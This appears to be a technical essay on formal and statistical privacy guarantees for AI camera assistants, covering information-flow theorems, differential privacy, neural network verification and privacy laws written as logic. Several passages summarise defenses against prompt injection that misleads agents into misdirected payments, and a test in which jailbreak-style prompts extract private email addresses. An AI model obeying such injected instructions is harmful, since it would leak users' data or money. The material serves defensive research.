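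Learning whether a request is refused gives the company, on average, at most one bit of information about whether a guest is present. If the company had put the chance of a guest at 50%, it gains exactly one bit. If it had put the chance at 10%, it gains 0.47 bits on average, but a refusal still makes it certain that a guest is there. An assistant that asks once a minute from six until eleven gets 300 answers, enough to time a guest's arrival and departure to the minute.

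An engine could avoid the leak by ignoring the picture and deciding by room or by app alone. A content-based rule needs declassification, a deliberate exception that lets a stated fact out. Let d(x) be 1 if an unwilling guest is in view and 0 otherwise. The weaker requirement is then that, for frames that differ only in unwilling guests,

d(x) = d(x′) implies R(x) = R(x′).

The engine may now reveal that such a guest is present, but nothing else about them. The error message "Ben has not consented" violates the requirement, because a frame with Ana in Ben's place has the same d but would produce a different message.

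Some exceptions are harder to accept. Under the household's third rule, a refusal reveals that there was something embarrassing to see.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, build explicit exceptions into a system for software agents. When a request fails a check on where data may go, an outside authority can approve that exact call, within limits the deployer set in advance. The approval doesn't change the label on the data and can't be reused for a later call. Kravchenko and colleagues call the result authorised and audited release and say that it is "not general noninterference". The authority may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, so the theorem establishes that an authority approved each exception, but not that the approval was wise.

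### A theorem for programs that call a language model

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a form of non-interference for programs that call a language model and act on its answers. The paper defines LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value carries a label. In the basic examples, a label can contain the marks S (secret), U (untrusted), both or neither, and a value computed from two others gets every mark in either of their labels.

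The conversation with the model has a label too. If the program puts a secret region of a frame into the conversation, the whole conversation becomes secret, and so does every later answer, including "the keys are on the desk". To avoid this, a program can ask about the guest in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. The answer about the guest stays secret, but the main conversation remains public.

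Tools test labels before they act. A tool that sends data to the company would assert that its input has no S, and the program stops if the assertion fails. LLMbda also labels the current branch of the program, so everything inside "if a guest is present" counts as secret. It applies the stricter monitor's rule and stops a secret branch that would add to a public conversation.

The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights. It treats the model as a source of random answers whose probabilities depend only on the conversation so far. The formal version uses an oracle, an imaginary table with an answer for every call and every possible conversation. Garby and colleagues prove that drawing this table at random and then running the program with no further randomness gives the same distribution of results as calling a random model during the run. The equivalence assumes that the model's answers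 to separate calls are independent, so it wouldn't cover a service that remembers earlier conversations.

With random answers, non-interference has to compare probabilities. Take two inputs that differ only in secrets, and let μ and ν give the probability of each visible result. The probabilities may add up to less than one. The missing part is the chance that the program runs forever or stops at a failed check. The theorem, called termination-insensitive probabilistic non-interference, guarantees that some ω is at least as large as both μ and ν for every result and still adds up to at most one. For example:

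| Visible result | Guest present (μ) | Doorway empty (ν) | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On the desk" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| "Not found" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

This pair satisfies the definition. If both programs always finished, both totals would be one and the definition would require μ and ν to be equal. Otherwise, the distance between them (half the sum of the differences) can't exceed the average probability of not finishing. Here the distance and the average probability are both 0.15.

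This allowance is large for a camera. A program that always finishes when the doorway is empty, and always stops without finishing when an unwilling guest appears, satisfies the theorem with ω = ν, so the theorem permits the one-bit leak by refusal. Garby and colleagues accept this as standard for such guarantees, but point out that the leak becomes serious if something outside the system can rerun the program freely.

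The proof defines a second way of running the program, which replaces a computation with an empty placeholder as soon as its label becomes secret. This version never uses the secret, so it gives the same distribution for both inputs. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the original program. Its distribution is therefore the ω that the definition requires.

Lean checks the whole argument. The interpreter in the proof is also the program that calls the language model, whereas Cedar's deployed engine is separate from its Lean model. The network call remains unverified.

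LLMbda has an explicit command, endorse, that removes the U mark from a value. A second theorem shows that endorsing data can't expose secrets, however freely a program does it. A household would instead need a command that removes the S mark. Garby and colleagues note that the same construction covers this if the two kinds of mark swap roles, but the remaining guarantee is then about trust instead of secrecy.

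An agent written in LLMbda resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the simulated banking service in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that read untrusted data. The runs covered 16 tasks, with nine attempts per task to mislead the agent through what it read, repeated three times for each of three models. Without attacks, the agent completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL, an earlier defence with similar aims, completed 67% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on.

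About two-thirds of the task-attack pairs were easy to resist because the agent plans before it reads untrusted data, and its plan contained no action the attack could use. The tests mostly concern misdirected payments and none involves images, so they are better evidence that an agent can remain useful under strict label tracking than that such tracking keeps pictures private.

### The narrower guarantee of FIDES

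*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which also tracks labels through an agent, but its theorem covers less. The proof assumes a deterministic model and establishes explicit secrecy, which is defined for a given path through the program. If g is the combined effect of that path's steps on the stored data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must agree on everything public whenever the data sets d₁ and d₂ do. Because the path is fixed, the definition does not cover what an observer can learn from which path the program takes.

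Suppose the assistant mutes the doorbell through a cloud service whenever a guest is asleep on the sofa. The command contains no data about the guest, so explicit secrecy holds. But the service receives the command only when a guest is asleep, so receiving it reveals the guest's presence. LLMbda would treat the command as secret, and a tool with the right check would block it.

Costa and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker property. They argue that full non-interference would forbid nearly every tool call with public effects after a call that may have read a secret. An assistant that had looked at a private frame could then do almost nothing online for the rest of the task. The weaker property still stops direct copying of data, which is how most practical attacks of this kind work.

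FIDES can also record how much information an answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer holds at most one bit, a choice from a fixed list holds a little more, and free text has no limit. A policy can declassify short answers. For example, the household might release the answer to "is there a document in view?" but never the text of the letter. The limit applies to each answer separately, so ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer looking at one run can't tell an intended release from a leak.

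Strict tracking can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that writes a complete plan and checks every flow in it before acting. Turning on the flow checks lowered its success rate on AgentDojo tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the drop came from trust checks, which rejected plans that used outside data in sensitive actions. A household that tracked only secrecy might see a smaller drop, but the experiment doesn't separate the two kinds of check.

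### Where the labels come from

These theorems hold for any model, including one an attacker fully controls, but they take the labels as given. Garby and colleagues require the tool developer to label every source correctly. In Girrens and Wang's design, the deployer sets the labels and policies, and the threat model treats both as trusted.

The simplest way to label camera frames is by device. If every frame from a fixed camera in the study is secret, no detector has to find the bank letter. FIDES can express this with labels that list the permitted readers. Frames from the living room might have the readers {wearer, cousin}, and frames from the study only {wearer}. A collage of the two gets the intersection of these sets, so only the wearer may see it. The drawback is that the assistant can't have a picture of the keys on the study desk either.

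Because glasses move, each camera frame needs a room label. The system can estimate the wearer's position from a map, as VACMaps does, but the camera can capture a room the wearer isn't in. If the wearer is in the hall and the letter is visible through the study's open door, the frame would still be labeled "hall".

Labels based on content would let the household release the keys and protect the letter, but they depend on the perception step. If a system used VisGuardian's detector to mark secrets, it would treat every object the detector missed as public. The non-interference theorem would still hold even if the system released pictures of those objects.

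Content-based labels have a further problem even when the detector is perfect. If frames with a guest arrive marked secret and frames without one arrive marked public, the label itself reveals whether a guest is present. LLMbda's theorem doesn't rule out this leak, because it only compares inputs whose visible parts match, and these two kinds of frame have different visible labels. For the theorem to cover them, the system has to mark every frame secret on arrival and declassify the safe regions afterwards. The detector then decides what to declassify, so when it wrongly marks a region as safe, the policy authorises the release.

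Kravchenko and colleagues offer a way to limit the damage. Unlabeled data can enter their system as "unknown" and stay that way until a check needs a label, which a registered classifier then assigns. The label can't be more permissive than a ceiling set in advance, and if the classifier can't decide, the check fails. A household could let its detector clear a frame for family members but never for outside companies. At worst, a letter the detector missed would then reach the cousin. Within that ceiling, their guarantee still assumes that the classifier never assigns too permissive a label.

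### Adding noise instead of finding secrets

Differential privacy avoids the need to find every secret by limiting how much any one person can affect an answer. It applies to statistics, such as how many people walked past a camera. Two databases D and D′ are neighbours if they differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

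Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0, the two distributions must be identical, which is non-interference for one person's data. With ε = 1, the probabilities can differ by at most a factor of about 2.7. An observer who started with a 10% estimate that somebody was there could then raise it to at most 23%, whereas the refusal in the earlier example raised it to 100%.

The usual method adds random noise in proportion to the largest change one person could cause in the result. That change is easy to calculate for a table with one row per person. It is harder to calculate for a video, because a person may appear in thousands of frames and an analyst's neural network could process them in any way.

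*Privid* (Cangialosi, Agarwal et al., 2022) solves this by defining what to protect by how long it is visible, instead of by identifying people. The camera's owner chooses a duration ρ and a number K, and Privid protects anything visible at most K times for at most ρ seconds each time. Videos that differ only in something visible within these limits count as neighbours, and the differential-privacy inequality applies to them. This covers a person's face, bag, bicycle and way of walking without the owner having to name any of them.

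An earlier version, *Privid* (2021), explains how the system enforces the limit. It cuts the video into short chunks and runs the analyst's model on each one separately. The model can't carry any information from one chunk to the next, and it can add only a fixed number of rows per chunk to a table. Privid computes a total or an average from the table, adds noise and releases only the noisy result. With chunks of c seconds and at most m rows per chunk, an event can affect at most

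m · K · (1 + ⌈ρ/c⌉)

rows, where ⌈ρ/c⌉ is ρ/c rounded up. The extra chunk allows for an event that begins in a chunk's last frame.

Suppose a visitor is in view for 30 seconds on arrival and 10 seconds on leaving, so that ρ = 30 and K = 2. With five-second chunks and one row per chunk, the visit can affect 1 × 2 × (1 + 6) = 14 rows. If each row adds at most one to a count and ε = 1, the noise has an average size of 14. That is an error of 1.4% for a street camera that counts 1,000 people, but more than twice the true count for a dinner party of six.

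The formula holds even if the analyst's model is wrong or malicious, because it counts every row the model could change. Perception matters only when the owner chooses ρ, and even a poor detector can be good enough for that. In one ten-minute video of a city street, the detector missed 76% of the people and vehicles. Combined with software that tracks objects between frames, it still estimated the longest appearance at 354 seconds, above the true 270. The estimates for two other videos were also conservative. Three short clips are weak evidence that this always works, but the guarantee weakens only gradually if someone stays in view slightly longer than ρ allows.

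The protection weakens much more over repeated visits. Someone who appears twice a day has the full protection for any single day. Over a week they appear 14 times instead of two, so ε becomes 7ε for the question of whether they appeared at all that week. With ε = 1, the factor is e⁷, or about 1,100, and an observer's estimate of the probability that they appeared could rise from 10% to over 99%.

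Privid also gives each frame a privacy budget. Each query uses part of the budget of every frame it covers, and Privid refuses a query if any of those frames has too little left. These refusals depend on earlier queries and not on what the camera recorded, so a refusal doesn't reveal what is in the footage.

The published paper reports that Privid increased error by 1% to 21% compared with a system without privacy protection. The 2021 version reports 79% accuracy for counting the people who walked towards a campus over 12 hours, and at least 98% for estimating the share of trees with leaves. Fixed masks helped by covering places where people or cars linger, such as benches and parking spaces. They cut the longest time a person or car was visible by a factor of 1.7 to 9.7, and they need no detector while the system runs because their positions never change.

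Little of this carries over to smart glasses. A guest who stays in view of a living-room camera for three hours spans 2,161 five-second chunks of video, so the noise would have to hide thousands of rows. Privid also answers only questions about totals and averages, so it can't report the location of an object such as a user's keys.

*CityOS* (2026), a design for city sensors, has an untrusted mode that follows Privid in assuming that every event in a time window could come from the same person. If a count can reach 100, the noise has to scale with 100, which is often too much for detailed measurements. The other mode departs from Privid by relying on the system's own detector to give each person a temporary identity and limit how much each can contribute. On the CityOS benchmark, a limit of nine covered everyone and reduced the noise about elevenfold. The guarantee in this mode is empirical,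 not formal, because it depends on the detector finding and tracking people correctly.

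## Attempts to verify the vision model itself

The theorems about policies and information flow don't cover the perception step. Covering it would require a proof about the network that processes the pixels. Researchers can produce such proofs for small image classifiers, but the models that judge privacy are far larger, and nobody has specified what they should detect in terms of pixels.

### Bounds on a whole set of images

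A neural network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs, and a property that the output should have for every input in the set. There are too many possible images to test one by one, so the verifier processes the whole set at once. It uses a method called bound propagation, which calculates limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer.

Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Suppose a network classifies a photograph of the bank letter, and one pixel may become darker or lighter by up to one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Let x be this change, so that −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The neurons compute

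h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x + 1),

and the output is y = h₂ − h₁ + 0.5, where a positive y means "document". The verifier has to show that y stays positive for every allowed x.

With simple intervals, h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 2. The lowest output these intervals allow combines the smallest h₂ with the largest h₁, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The proof therefore fails, although the property is true. An output of −0.5 would require x to be −1 for one neuron and 1 for the other, but the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same pixel. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns of "stupid mistakes" from such loose approximations, but reports that the general approach works well in practice.

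One remedy is branch and bound, which splits the set of inputs and calculates new limits for each part:

- If x is between −1 and 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so y is between 0.5 and 1.5.
- If x is between 0 and 1, then h₁ is between 0 and 1 and h₂ is between 1 and 2, so y is between 0.5 and 2.5.

Both ranges are positive, which completes the proof. Another remedy is to express the limits as straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. Over the allowed range, h₂ equals x + 1 and h₁ never exceeds (x + 1)/2. Therefore

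y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 ≥ 0.5,

and no split is necessary. The best tools combine both remedies and run them on graphics processors. Large networks are still difficult, because every neuron that could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, compares these tools every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for thirteen of them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers ran every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer, with no penalty for running out of time. On each benchmark the best tool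 received a score of 100 and the others a proportional score, so a tool could score at most 2,400 points across the 24 benchmarks in the main track.

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition with 2,344 points. It had also won in 2025, when the main track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second in 2026 with 2,278.6 points.

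α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Its results on six of the image benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small images, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small images, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
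| Indoor objects, moving camera (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small images, 10 classes (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG-16, an older design for classifying photographs, was the largest network in the competition. Its eighteen properties covered changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved fifteen of them in under half a minute each and the other three in about 18 minutes each.

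The vision transformers are closer in design to a VLM, but they are tiny, with two or three layers. They classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and are only about 60% accurate on unaltered images. The property to verify is that the answer stays the same when no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of the full range, the single step used in the two-neuron example. The benchmark excludes images that a basic method could verify and images with a known counterexample, so the 61.5% success rate applies to selected difficult cases.

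Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, in about a second each. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark can't confirm it. Its designers had filtered out the known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would score just as well. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal such faults. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

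Verifiers are complicated programs with bugs. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 wrong answers, and even α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A proof may also not hold for the network that actually runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. An output very close to the boundary can therefore fall on the other side. In the longer term, the competition's organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

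The sets of images are also very small compared with the variation in a home. MetaRoom is the closest benchmark to a home camera, since it tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves. It tests movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, which are much smaller than the movement of camera glasses each time the wearer breathes.

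### The distance to a vision-language model

Qwen2-VL-7B, a fairly small VLM, has about 7 billion parameters, some 50 times as many as VGG-16 and over 90,000 times as many as the larger of the competition's vision transformers. The comparison with the vision transformer is more informative, because VGG-16 consists mostly of weighted sums followed by max(0, ·), which these methods handle well, whereas a transformer's attention layers also multiply together values that depend on the input.

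Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, identify these products as a main difficulty. Existing approximations of them are often so loose that they cause frequent false alarms. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, then x multiplied by itself is between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as independent and returns −1 to 1. Their method obtains tighter bounds on most of the test tasks but takes more computing time.

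In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) go further and call verification from a model's weights "fundamentally incompatible" with modern language models. Besides the problems of scale and precision, they point out that companies don't release the weights of many leading models. A household that sends its frames to such a model can't give the verifier the weights it needs.

A proof can leave out the large model, as in one VNN-COMP benchmark for text. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The verifier takes a box containing the lists for several rewordings of a sentence and checks whether the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. In a camera system, the same method could verify a small "document"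 classifier that works on a VLM's internal numbers. The proof would cover every point in the box, but it would not show that the VLM places a new photograph of a letter inside it. A counterexample would also be hard to interpret, since there may be no real picture that produces those numbers.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, which usually makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues tested a seven-layer network trained this way on CIFAR-10. When the allowed change was 2/255, the network classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the correct answer stable for 66.0%. For a version trained for changes of 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images was 57.2%, and the proven share was 35.5%. Even this larger change is barely visible in most photographs.

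### A document has no definition in pixels

Faster computers and better bounds might one day make VLMs verifiable, but the verifier would still need a property to prove. The competition's image tasks mostly use local robustness. For a given image x₀, a network f and an allowed change ε, it requires that

if every pixel of x differs from x₀ by at most ε, then f(x) = f(x₀).

This is precise because it refers only to pixels and the network's own output, but it doesn't require that output to be correct. If the detector finds no document in a photograph of the bank letter, a verifier could prove that it also finds none in any of the neighbouring images, which would mean the letter leaks in all of them.

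If small pixel changes must never alter the network's answer for any possible image, the network has to give every image the same answer. Any photograph of the letter can be turned into a photograph of the bare desk in at most 255 steps, each changing no pixel by more than 1/255. If no step may change the answer, both photographs must get the same one. A useful requirement has to specify where the answer should change, and that requires a way to tell which images show a document.

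Seshia, Desai and colleagues conclude in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that a formal specification of a task that imitates human perception is "very hard, if not impossible" to write. A definition of "this shows a private document" in terms of pixels would already be a perfect detector, so the household wouldn't need the network. The word "private" makes this harder, because a bank letter and a takeaway menu can look alike from across the room.

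Partial specifications are easier. Seshia and colleagues discuss invariance, the requirement that an answer stay the same under changes that don't affect the meaning. For example, a car detector should still find the car when it appears elsewhere in the picture. The household could require that a detector give the same answer about a document when it moves across the desk. This requirement would expose some erratic detectors, but a detector that never finds documents would pass.

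### Borrowing a definition

If people can't write the definition, a simulator might supply one. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues) proposes this for perception systems. A simulator builds each image from a description of the scene, so it has a record of what the image contains. "Shows a document" can then mean that the simulator placed a document in view. The verifier can in principle check every scene the simulator can build, instead of every possible combination of pixels. The proof covers only those scenes, so if the simulator's documents are all flat white sheets, it doesn't apply to a crumpled, partly covered letter.

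A second neural network can serve the same purpose. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator network produces road images from a chosen distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. Another network estimates from the image how far away the vehicle ahead is, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. This reduces the input from thousands of pixel values to five numbers. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 tasks and found the property false in 12 of them.

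The household could use a second network to detect documents, and ask for a proof that the engine never releases an image in which the second network detects one. But if both networks were trained on similar photographs, they might well miss the same letter. People would still have to test the second network against their own idea of a document, and the formal result would be no more reliable than that test.

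Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead of the network. In their example of automatic emergency braking, a moving car must always keep a minimum distance from obstacles, a requirement that can be stated exactly without defining what an obstacle looks like. For the household, the corresponding requirement is that no frame leaves while an unwilling guest is present. Whether the guest is present is a fact about the room, and a person can record it for a set of test images without defining it in pixels.

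### Replacing the camera with its error rates

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used such records to analyse an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A camera photographs the taxiway, and a 24-layer network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A controller then uses these estimates to steer. The safety requirements are that the aircraft never strays more than eight metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

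The analysis leaves out both the camera and the network. In their place it uses a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the network mistakes each true state for another. For the heading, divided into three classes, the counts from 11,108 labelled images were:

| True class | Estimated 0 | Estimated 1 | Estimated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| 1 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| 2 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

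Dividing each count by the total for its row gives a probability. For example, when the true class is 0, the network estimates it correctly with probability 4,748/7,035, or 0.675. Păsăreanu and colleagues combined these probabilities with simple models of the aircraft and the controller. PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour, can then calculate the probability that the aircraft ever breaks a safety requirement.

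The size of this replacement depends on the number of classes, not the number of parameters in the network. The method would therefore work for a VLM with billions of parameters, even one the household can use only over the internet.

Suppose a household's detector misses a guest in 2% of frames, and the guest stays in view for 100 frames. If the engine releases any frame in which the detector finds nobody, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If it waits for two such frames in a row, the chance falls to about 4%. A model checker can do the same calculation for much more complicated rules.

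But these figures assume, as the taxiing model does, that the detector's errors are independent from frame to frame. Real errors often persist, and the detector may miss the guest under the blanket in all 100 frames. If it misses 2% of guests for their whole stay and always finds the others, the chance of a leak is 2% under either rule, so waiting for a second frame doesn't help. To choose between the rules, the household would need to measure how errors in one frame depend on errors in earlier frames, which an ordinary confusion matrix doesn't record.

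Păsăreanu and colleagues also examined a check that runs alongside the network and rejects images on which the network is less likely to be accurate. The check accepted 82.1% of the test images. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and after too many rejections in a row it stops or enters a safe mode. If rejections were independent, three in a row would occur about 0.6% of the time. A privacy system could withhold the frame in that case, though this would cause some needless refusals.

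The values in the table, including the zero, are estimates. None of the 2,101 images in class 1 were classified as class 2, so the basic model assigns that mistake a probability of zero, but a larger sample might contain one. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculated confidence intervals, which give a range for the probability of failure that accounts for the limited number of images.

### Certificates from samples

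A statistical certificate applies the same reasoning to the model as a whole. The tester draws n independent cases from a defined source, counts the failures and calculates a limit on the true failure rate. With no failures, taking logarithms of the earlier equation (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the 95% upper limit is

p ≈ 3/n.

If a detector makes no mistakes on 3,000 frames, the tester can claim an error rate below 0.1%. A single mistake would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

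A rate of 0.1% still allows five errors a day if the camera records 5,000 frames a day that the household wants to keep private. To support a claim of less than one error a year, the tester would need about 5.5 million frames without a mistake, which is three years of recording. (A ceiling around the model can limit where the wrongly released frames go.)

The frames also have to be independent. At four frames a second, a camera records 3,000 frames in twelve and a half minutes, and they may all show the same guest in the same chair. Such frames provide little more evidence about other guests than a single photograph would. A proper sample would include frames from many homes, days and visitors. Each test would also need a new sample, because if developers correct the model after a failure and test it again on the same frames, a perfect score no longer supports the 3/n limit.

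Chaudhary and colleagues built Lumos, a programming language for describing the source of test cases and calculating certificates. In one experiment they used a driving simulator to test two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on 200 images for each combination of question and weather. These are the 95% intervals for the rate of correct answers:

| Question | Model | Clear noon | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
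| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop here? | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop here? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

The road was always clear for a right turn, so every wrong answer to that question was too cautious. In one rainy scene, Qwen2-VL advised against the turn because of poor visibility. A privacy engine with this fault would refuse too much but leak nothing. Mistakes about stopping can be dangerous. LLaVA, for example, described the road as clear when a barrier was directly ahead. A certificate therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of error.

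The results also show that a certificate obtained under one set of conditions can fail to hold under another. Testing Qwen2-VL only at noon in clear weather would have certified a success rate of at least 78% on right turns, but in the rain the rate was at most 10%. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the source of images never changes. In a home, it changes when the household buys a new lamp, winter comes, or the company updates the model.

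Testing each condition separately helps, but it takes more data. Six rooms in daylight and lamplight make twelve conditions, which would need 36,000 clean frames at 3,000 each. Each of the twelve limits would have a 5% chance of being wrong, so to be 95% confident in all of them together, the tester can divide the 5% by twelve. This raises the 3 in 3/n to about 5.5 and the total to nearly 66,000 frames.

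The tester also needs a way to decide which answers count as failures. In the driving tests, the correct answers came from the simulator's record of the scene. For less clear-cut properties, Chaudhary and colleagues allow a rule, a classifier or another language model to act as judge. They acknowledge that the certificate is only as good as the judge, and that building flawless judges for subjective properties remains an open problem. To test the household's third rule, the tester would need a judge that can reliably recognize what is embarrassing.

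What is counted can change the result considerably. Chaudhary and colleagues also tested whether language models reveal private email addresses when a prompt combines an email text with instructions designed to defeat the model's safeguards. When they took one answer per prompt under default settings, Qwen3-4B kept the address private in 94% to 99% of cases. They then used a tool that considers all the answers the model could give to each prompt and calculates lower and upper limits on the probability that it keeps the address private. These limits averaged 52% and 76% over ten sets of prompts, so the model had on average at least a 24% chance of revealing an address. A household would need to know which measure a certificate uses.

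Even a correct certificate describes only an average over the chosen source of cases, and an attacker doesn't choose cases at random. Suppose the detector fails on one frame in 10,000, and a visitor discovers that a certain patterned cloth causes the failure. The visitor can then hide the bank letter from the detector at will by laying the cloth over it, even though the certified rate still holds for ordinary frames.

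## Case studies of privacy law and norms written as logic

A solver can check a rule only after someone has written it in a formal language, and most privacy rules exist only as prose. Researchers translated two US privacy laws by hand long before language models could attempt it. They wrote every clause about disclosing information as a formula, but most formulas contain at least one condition that only a person can judge.

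### Norms about flows of information

The work builds on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it comes from. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to her doctor but not to her employer. In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues list what a norm depends on: the roles of the sender, the recipient and the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the terms on which the information passes, such as consent, notice or confidentiality.

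Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned what they call "some aspects" of the theory into temporal logic. A positive norm allows a flow if a condition holds, and a negative norm allows it only if a condition holds. Let θ describe the roles and the type of information, and let ψ be a condition on past or future events. The two kinds of norm then have the forms

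positive: θ ∧ ψ

negative: θ implies ψ

and a flow is proper if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm. Cedar's rules combine in much the same way. A positive norm works like a permit rule, and a negative norm works like a forbid rule with an exception.

The difference between "if" and "only if" matters when the condition fails. Suppose a guest hasn't consented to a picture. If consent is a condition in a positive norm, that norm doesn't allow the flow, but another one still might. If it is a condition in a negative norm, that norm forbids the flow even when another norm would allow it.

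A rule from US financial law shows a complete norm. A bank may not disclose a customer's private financial information to an outside company unless it has first given the customer a chance to opt out. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, write this as a negative norm. For a sender p₁, a recipient p₂, a customer q and information of type t at time x, it is, in slightly simplified notation:

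institution(p₁) ∧ ¬affiliate(p₂, p₁) ∧ consumer(q, p₁) ∧ private-financial(t)

implies

(q has not opted out) since (p₁ sent q a notice at some time y ≤ x − c)

"A since B" is true if B happened and A has held from then until now. Suppose c is 30 days, the bank sends the notice on 1 March, and the customer opts out on 20 May. A disclosure on 15 March breaks the norm because the customer has had only two weeks to reply. One on 15 April is lawful, and one on 1 June breaks the norm because the customer has opted out. DeYoung and colleagues inferred that the customer must have time to respond, but the clause gives no value for c, so somebody has to choose one.

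### Two laws as formulas

DeYoung and colleagues formalised all the requirements about transmitting information in two laws, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which covers financial information, and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers health information. The result takes up about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations.

HIPAA forbids whatever it doesn't list, while GLBA allows whatever it doesn't forbid. HIPAA's 84 clauses consist of 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions, and GLBA's 15 clauses consist of 5 negative norms and 10 exceptions. Because GLBA has no positive norms, the researchers had to add one that is always true to fit the law into the same structure.

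DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010) left the remaining sections of GLBA and HIPAA out of their formalization. In the full version of their paper, *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, they call these sections "inherently incompatible with logical formalization for operational purposes". One section requires government agencies to set "appropriate standards" for the security of customer records. It describes no particular flow of information, so a formula would have nothing to permit or deny. The counts of clauses therefore exclude some of the least precise parts of the laws.

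The 2006 logic needed three extensions: purposes, clock time, and rules that refer to themselves. The third comes from a GLBA clause under which an outside company that received data from a bank may give it to another outside company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. "Lawful" appears in its own definition, and such a definition can have several solutions. For example, "this transfer is lawful if it is lawful" is consistent whether or not the transfer is lawful. DeYoung and colleagues choose the solution that allows the most, because a translation shouldn't add restrictions that the law doesn't contain. A household writing a ceiling would have reason to choose the solution that allows the least.

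### Conditions that only a person can judge

One HIPAA clause lets a hospital give police information to identify someone who has admitted taking part in a violent crime, if the hospital believes the crime may have seriously harmed the victim. The lecture slides *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* divide this clause into "black-and-white" and "grey" concepts. A program can check the black-and-white concepts, which are that the hospital sent a message, the recipient is a police officer, the data are health information and the person made the admission earlier. The grey concepts are the purpose of the disclosure and the hospital's belief about the harm. The clause's logical formula represents each of these as a named but undefined predicate, so a person has to supply its value.

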